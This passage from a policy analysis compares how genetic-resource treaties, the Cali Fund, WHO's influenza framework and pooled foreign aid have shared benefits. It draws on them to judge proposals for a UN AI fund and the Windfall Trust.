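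In all of these groups, givers and receivers also changed places, which is harder to reproduce. Most Maghribi traders were agents in one deal and merchants in the next. A good Ache hunter might come home empty-handed tomorrow or break a leg next month, and a farmer who lends grain this year may borrow it after the next drought. Laboratory players all start with the same number of tokens. The evidence therefore gives some support to developers insuring one another, but much less to transfers from a developer to Bolivia, which will never be the one with a surplus to share.

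## Evidence from international funds, treaties and aid

Bolivia's plants, animals and microbes carry genetic information that companies can use to develop new drugs, cosmetics and crops. For more than 30 years, states have tried to make companies that profit from genetic resources share the proceeds with the countries that conserve them. They have tried both separate contracts and pooled funds, which makes this the closest comparison to sharing the gains from AI.

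### Separate contracts for plants and microbes

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), which took effect in 1993, says that countries should share in the gains from the use of their genetic resources. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, puts this into practice through two-party contracts. A company that wants to study a plant may need permission from the country where it grows, and the two agree on a price. In one such agreement, Ethiopia was to receive $50,000 at the start, $2,000 a year and 3.5% of net profits. A product with a yearly net profit of $1 million would bring Ethiopia $37,000 a year.

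In 2026 most member countries reported for the first time on what they had received. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) puts the total since 2014 at about $53 million. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), two lawyers who read a slightly larger set of reports, put it at about $54 million, or around $6.2 million a year. Only 22 of the 65 reporting countries that have laws on the subject received any of the money. India received about $35 million, and ten countries reported less than $100,000 each.

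These figures are rough. Countries used different currencies and periods, South Korea keeps its receipts confidential to protect trade secrets, and South Africa left out what companies paid directly to the people who harvest the plants. But no plausible correction would make the total large. Governments aim to raise at least $200 billion a year for nature by 2030.

The reports suggest several reasons for the low payments. Many countries still have no working system. Only 66 of the protocol's 142 members said they had all the rules they needed, and 65 had a "checkpoint", such as a patent office that checks whether a company got permission. Many permits cover only academic research, which earns nothing. Commercial products take years to reach the market. Costa Rica says its 1990s agreements with drug companies never produced much, while newer ones for cosmetics and food supplements pay sooner.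 A country can also ask for too much. Peru set its rate for the use of traditional knowledge at 15% of net sales, which companies considered too high, and has struggled to reach any agreements.

Van Vooren and Gevrenova mostly blame the cost of dealing with so many countries separately. They report from their own practice that a large company may spend between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year complying with more than 100 national laws, and that a few spend over $10 million. A single company can therefore spend more on compliance in a year than all 22 countries together receive. Both lawyers work for a firm that advises these companies, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the newer pool described below, so they have reasons to prefer a single payment. Even so, 5 developers dealing with 100 separate beneficiary states would have the same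 problem.

Contracts have done better at delivering benefits other than money. The CBD Secretariat found that 59 countries had received such benefits, about 80% of those that require permission for access. Researchers from Malawi learned to analyse genomes in their partners' laboratories, and the partners paid for some of them to study for doctorates. In Ethiopia, an agreement on a type of sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that pumps water to a village around the clock. Benefits like these would be hard to arrange through a pool with one payout rule.

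### The plant treaty

Separate contracts suit a drug that comes from one plant, but they work badly for crops. A modern wheat variety may descend from seeds collected in dozens of countries, and nobody could say how much each contributed. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004 and now with 155 members, therefore set up a shared pool of seeds. Breeders can take seeds of 35 food crops and 29 forage plants from the collections the treaty covers, under one standard contract. Some breeders owe money to a Benefit-sharing Fund, which pays for projects on crop diversity.

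The contract lets breeders choose between two rates, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025). Under the first, a company pays 0.77% of its sales of any new product that contains material from the pool, but only if it stops others from using that product for research and breeding. Under the second, it pays 0.5% of its sales of all products of that crop, whatever they contain.

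Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, of which $10 million comes from a new variety bred partly from the pool. The first option costs $77,000 a year, or nothing if the company lets other breeders work with the variety. The second costs $500,000 a year. Almost any company would choose the first option and share the variety, which is good for plant breeding but brings the fund no money. The first payment under these sales rules came only in 2018, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. Governments have supplied most of the fund's other money, and its latest round of grants provided $11 million for 28 projects.

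Members began trying to fix the payment rules in 2013, but after 14 meetings of a working group, they failed to agree in Lima in November 2025. Most developing countries wanted every user to pay a regular subscription covering everything in the pool. Many rich countries wanted to keep the option of paying only for particular material. Members also disagreed on whether to charge for genetic data and whether to add more crops to the pool. The treaty's governing body decides by consensus, so any of these disputes could block the whole package.

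Not all the beneficiaries regretted the reform's failure. Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* described it as a reprieve for biodiversity-rich countries, because the reform would have weakened their rights over their own plants and made it easier for companies to take them without paying. The beneficiaries of a pool also have to give something up, in this case the power to refuse a particular company. India, which earns about $4 million a year from separate agreements, has more to lose from this than a country that earns nothing from them.

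### The Cali Fund

Digital data weakened the case for contracts further. Once a laboratory has put a plant's DNA sequence online, a company can use it without visiting the country or touching the plant. The three main public databases record 34 million downloads a year, and users can remain anonymous. Only 16% of the sequences give a country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

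In 2024, at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, the convention's members gave up on tracing individual sequences and created a shared pool, the Cali Fund. Companies in sectors that rely on genetic data should pay it 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Small firms are exempt. Hindustan Times' *Cali COP16 takeaways* reported that the rule covers companies exceeding two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

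A study from the London School of Economics counted 21,690 companies that might contribute. If all of them paid at the suggested rates, the fund would get about $3.65 billion a year, and a more cautious estimate is $929 million. The fund opened in February 2025, and by 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies.

The 15 largest drug companies had profits of about $161 billion in 2025. Under the fund's guidelines they could have given about $756 million, according to an analysis reported in Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026), but they gave nothing. The $756 million is less than half of 1% of their profits, presumably because a very profitable company would give less if its contribution were based on revenue rather than profit.

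The convention's members have also invited the AI sector to contribute, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. The first payment, of $1,000, came from TierraViva AI, a British firm.

The simplest explanation for the shortfall is that nobody has to pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank on sustainable development, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A campaigner quoted in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* said that no country has, or is discussing, a law that rewards companies for contributing. This is the free-rider problem from the example of the town that needs a dike, with 21,690 residents.

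Companies give other reasons, some of them fair:

- **They may not use the data.** The drug industry's international federation says that not every medicine depends on digital genetic data, so a charge on a company's whole revenue could be out of proportion. IDDRI sees the same point from the other side, warning that companies can easily deny using the data, and with anonymous downloads nobody can prove otherwise.
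- **They may have to pay twice.** The separate national laws still apply, and 14 of the 22 countries that reported receiving money have laws that cover genetic data as well as samples. Companies want a certificate of payment that every country will accept.
- **They don't know where the money will go.** A director of WWF-India told AFP that this was the main hurdle companies raised.

The fund's legal form is also in dispute. According to Third World Network, campaign groups complained in August 2026 that the fund's governing agreement treats the payments as donations. This matters because a donor, unlike a debtor, can stop paying or attach conditions.

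In October 2026 the convention's members met in Yerevan, Armenia. They confirmed the suggested rates, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, but postponed most of the remaining rules until 2028. Astrid Schomaker, the head of the convention, called the fund's receipts disappointing but not surprising, since companies need time to get to know a new instrument. More time may not be enough, however. A study for the convention estimates that the fund could raise from $5 million to $1 billion a year. It can reach the upper figure only if the rules make clear who should pay and whether paying exempts a company from the national laws, and governments have postponed both questions.

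Separate contracts have brought in $6.2 million a year, about a thousand times the Cali Fund's roughly $6,000. The gap is weak evidence about pools in general. A country with a working law can refuse a permit to a company that won't pay, but the Cali Fund can't withhold anything, because the databases are open to everyone. A fairer comparison would use a pool that can deny access to companies that don't pay.

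### Virus samples for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a benefit-sharing arrangement for influenza viruses. Its network of laboratories collects the viruses from around the world, and vaccine makers need them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu after it learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford. The dispute led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

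Under the framework's standard contract, a manufacturer that wants samples of a flu virus with pandemic potential has to choose commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or reserving that much for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay a combined $28 million a year towards its cost, half of what it cost to run when the framework began. These contributions have added up to well over $200 million.

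| Arrangement | Design | What a company that won't pay can lose | Payments by users in a typical year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya Protocol | Separate contracts | A permit, where the country has a working law | About $6.2 million |
| Plant treaty | Pool | Very little, since it can choose terms that cost nothing | Close to nothing |
| Cali Fund | Pool | Nothing | About $6,000 |
| Influenza framework | Pool | Virus samples from the WHO network | About $28 million |

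The most successful of the four cases is a pool, and so are the two least successful. Receipts follow the third column much more closely than the second. Four cases can't prove a rule, and they differ in other ways. For example, there are only a few dozen significant flu-vaccine makers, so WHO can approach each one individually. But the pattern fits the theory of promises without courts, in which a payer keeps paying only while someone can withdraw something it needs.

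Flu also suits the arrangement because the virus keeps changing, so manufacturers of seasonal vaccine depend on the same laboratories for new strains every year. But a company needs to download a gene sequence only once.

The larger part of the bargain remains untested. There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so no manufacturer has had to hand over a tenth of its vaccine while its own government was demanding every dose.

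WHO's members are trying to extend the bargain to other diseases. Under the pandemic agreement they adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The members left the details to an annex on sharing samples and benefits, and no country can sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. A working group was still negotiating it in July 2026, according to Van Vooren and Gevrenova (Van Vooren has been the drug industry's lead lawyer on the talks). The United States, where many of the relevant companies are based, stayed out of the talks after early 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. It has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity.

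### Does a common fund give better aid?

Foreign aid offers much more data on where the money goes. A government can give aid directly to another country or through a multilateral body such as the World Bank, which pools money from many donors.

The clearest difference is that direct aid follows the donor's political interests more closely than aid through a common fund does. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) studies the council's ten rotating seats, which countries hold for two years. A country's vote becomes valuable to the United States when it takes one of these seats. The paper finds that the country's American aid then rises by 59% and its UN aid by 8%, and that both fall again when it leaves.

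The 8% shows that donors can still influence a pooled fund. Nearly all of it came through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has historically had great control. A fund's independence depends on its board, so an AI fund run by its largest contributors would probably show a similar bias.

In *Bilateral versus Multilateral Aid Channels*, a research review for the Overseas Development Institute, Gulrajani (2016) also concluded that multilateral aid is less political than bilateral aid and more responsive to what recipients ask for. She found no solid evidence that it is more efficient or effective.

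*Relative Effectiveness of Bilateral and Multilateral Aid on Development Outcomes* (Biscaye, Reynolds and Anderson, 2017) reviewed 45 studies of how bilateral and multilateral aid affect economic growth, the quality of government, health and education, and other investment. It found no consistent difference between their effects.

The choice between multilateral and bilateral aid may still matter. "Multilateral" covers both the World Bank and tiny UN agencies, and donors often use both channels in the same country at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Aid also tends to go where things are already going badly. But the aid record does not support the claim that a pooled AI fund would achieve more per dollar than direct transfers. The claim that a pool would reach countries without powerful allies is better supported.

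### Pooled money with strings attached

Donors can appear to pay into a common fund while keeping control of their money. An earmarked contribution goes through a multilateral body, but the donor decides which country, project or theme it is for. Donors' reasons for earmarking include wanting to show voters what their taxes paid for and distrusting how the organisation would spend the money.

Suppose ten donors each give 100 units to a fund that would pay 20 countries 50 units each. If one donor earmarks its 100 for an ally, the ally gets 100 and the other 19 countries share 900, or about 47 each. An earmark of only 50 would change nothing, because the fund could count it towards the 50 the ally was due anyway. An earmark therefore has an effect only when it exceeds what the fund would have paid. If all ten donors earmark everything, no common rule is left, and the fund only passes on money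 for 10 sets of two-party deals while still having to pay its staff.

Roughly a third of what rich donor countries gave through multilateral bodies in 2020 was earmarked, according to the OECD, which tracks aid. In the UN system, the earmarked share is well over half. WHO can spend its membership fees as it sees fit, but they cover less than a fifth of its budget.

Donors that earmark money to make sure it is well spent may get less for it. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) studied projects at the World Bank and several other development banks. They found that earmarked money made projects more expensive to supervise, because each donor wanted its own reports, and that the projects then performed worse.

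But donors may give less if they can't earmark their contributions. The Yerevan meeting provides slight evidence of this. Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* reports that the Netherlands alone committed $500 million to a facility that rewards countries for protecting tropical forests, while six contributors together pledged $60 million to the general fund for the world's biodiversity plan. Both are pooled funds, but the forest facility has a single purpose that donors can easily explain.

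### The UN's global fund for AI

The United Nations has been discussing a common fund for AI since 2024, when the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended one. The fund would take money and contributions in kind, such as computing time, from governments and companies. An independent body would run it, and it would help poorer countries get the computers, data and training they need to use AI. The Secretary-General then sent the General Assembly a report on how to pay for this, titled "Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building" (World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2025).

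In February 2026 António Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. The fund does not exist yet, so it has made no payments.

Three billion dollars is about 36 cents for each person on Earth, which is small for a fund meant to share the gains of a transformative technology. The money could pay for a good deal of training and some shared computers. Dennis and colleagues think that low-risk measures like these can go ahead before there is agreement on anything more ambitious.

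The main worry is that the report proposes voluntary contributions. Since it opened, the Cali Fund has collected about 0.0007% of what it could have raised even by the cautious estimate. At that rate, a fund seeking $3 billion would collect about $20,000. The AI fund should do better, because governments could contribute as well as companies, as they have to the plant treaty's fund. But a fund that depends on government donations is an aid programme, and it would compete with vaccines and food for money.

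AI is an easier case than genetic data in two respects. It is clear which companies build the leading models, so a developer can't avoid paying by saying that it doesn't use AI. There are also only five or six of these companies, so they could sign an assurance contract in which each promises to pay only if the others do, whereas a joint pledge from 21,690 companies is impractical.

The fear of paying twice would probably be worse. A developer might already owe a national profit tax, have given shares to a public fund at home and have promised investment in the Gulf. It would want a UN payment to count against some of these. Only the governments that levy the charges could allow that, not the UN, and they would give up revenue to benefit foreigners.

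A UN fund for AI would also have nothing to withhold. The flu network can refuse to supply a virus, but the fund would have no computers, chips or data that OpenAI or Google needs. Its members do control things these companies need, including customers, electricity and public contracts. They could agree to buy AI services only from companies that contribute, which would resemble the levy on non-signers considered earlier. Data is probably the weakest thing they could offer, because developers have already copied much of what countries have published online, like the sequences in the gene databases, and don't need to ask for it again. Access to a market or a power grid is more like a flu strain, because developers need it again each year.

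Contributions in kind raise a further problem, because a company that gives computing time usually gives time on its own machines, with its own models. If half of the $3 billion came as credits for one company's cloud, that company would decide what recipients got, and their schools and ministries would come to depend on its products. The contribution would be earmarked, and a two-party deal without the UN could produce much the same result. A rule that donated computing must be usable with any model would reduce the danger, but it would also make giving less attractive.

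Finally, host countries would have to at least tolerate the fund. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A fund for training would involve much less control than that, so the US government might leave it alone, but would be unlikely to make American companies pay into it.

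### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust is a non-profit project that grew out of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It has worked on designing an international institution to hold part of AI's extreme profits and distribute them to people everywhere. A Windfall Clause would need a distributor for the money it raised, and the trust is a natural candidate. So far the trust has done research and design, and it has no windfall to distribute.

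Like the UN fund, its main weakness is that developers would have to choose to pay. It is in a worse position than the UN fund in two other ways. It has no member governments, so it can't offer market access or threaten to withhold it, and it can't relieve contributors of national taxes.

The trust has an advantage in timing, because a pledge that binds a company only if its profits become enormous costs it very little today, whereas the Cali Fund asks for cash this year from firms whose rivals pay nothing. The trust could also avoid the Cali Fund's dispute over donations by having developers sign contracts that create a debt. It could then sue for the money in the courts of the developer's own country, at least for as long as those courts could make the developer pay. If the trust relied on promises to donate, it would have the same problem as the Cali Fund, with much larger sums at stake.

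Companies would still ask how the trust planned to spend the money. This was the obstacle companies cited most often with the Cali Fund, and a new private body has no track record. Small early payments would help, as the Windfall Clause's 1% bracket is meant to, by letting the trust show what it did with a few million dollars before anyone had to trust it with billions. The first few million would have to come from philanthropists or from developers willing to pay before their rivals did.
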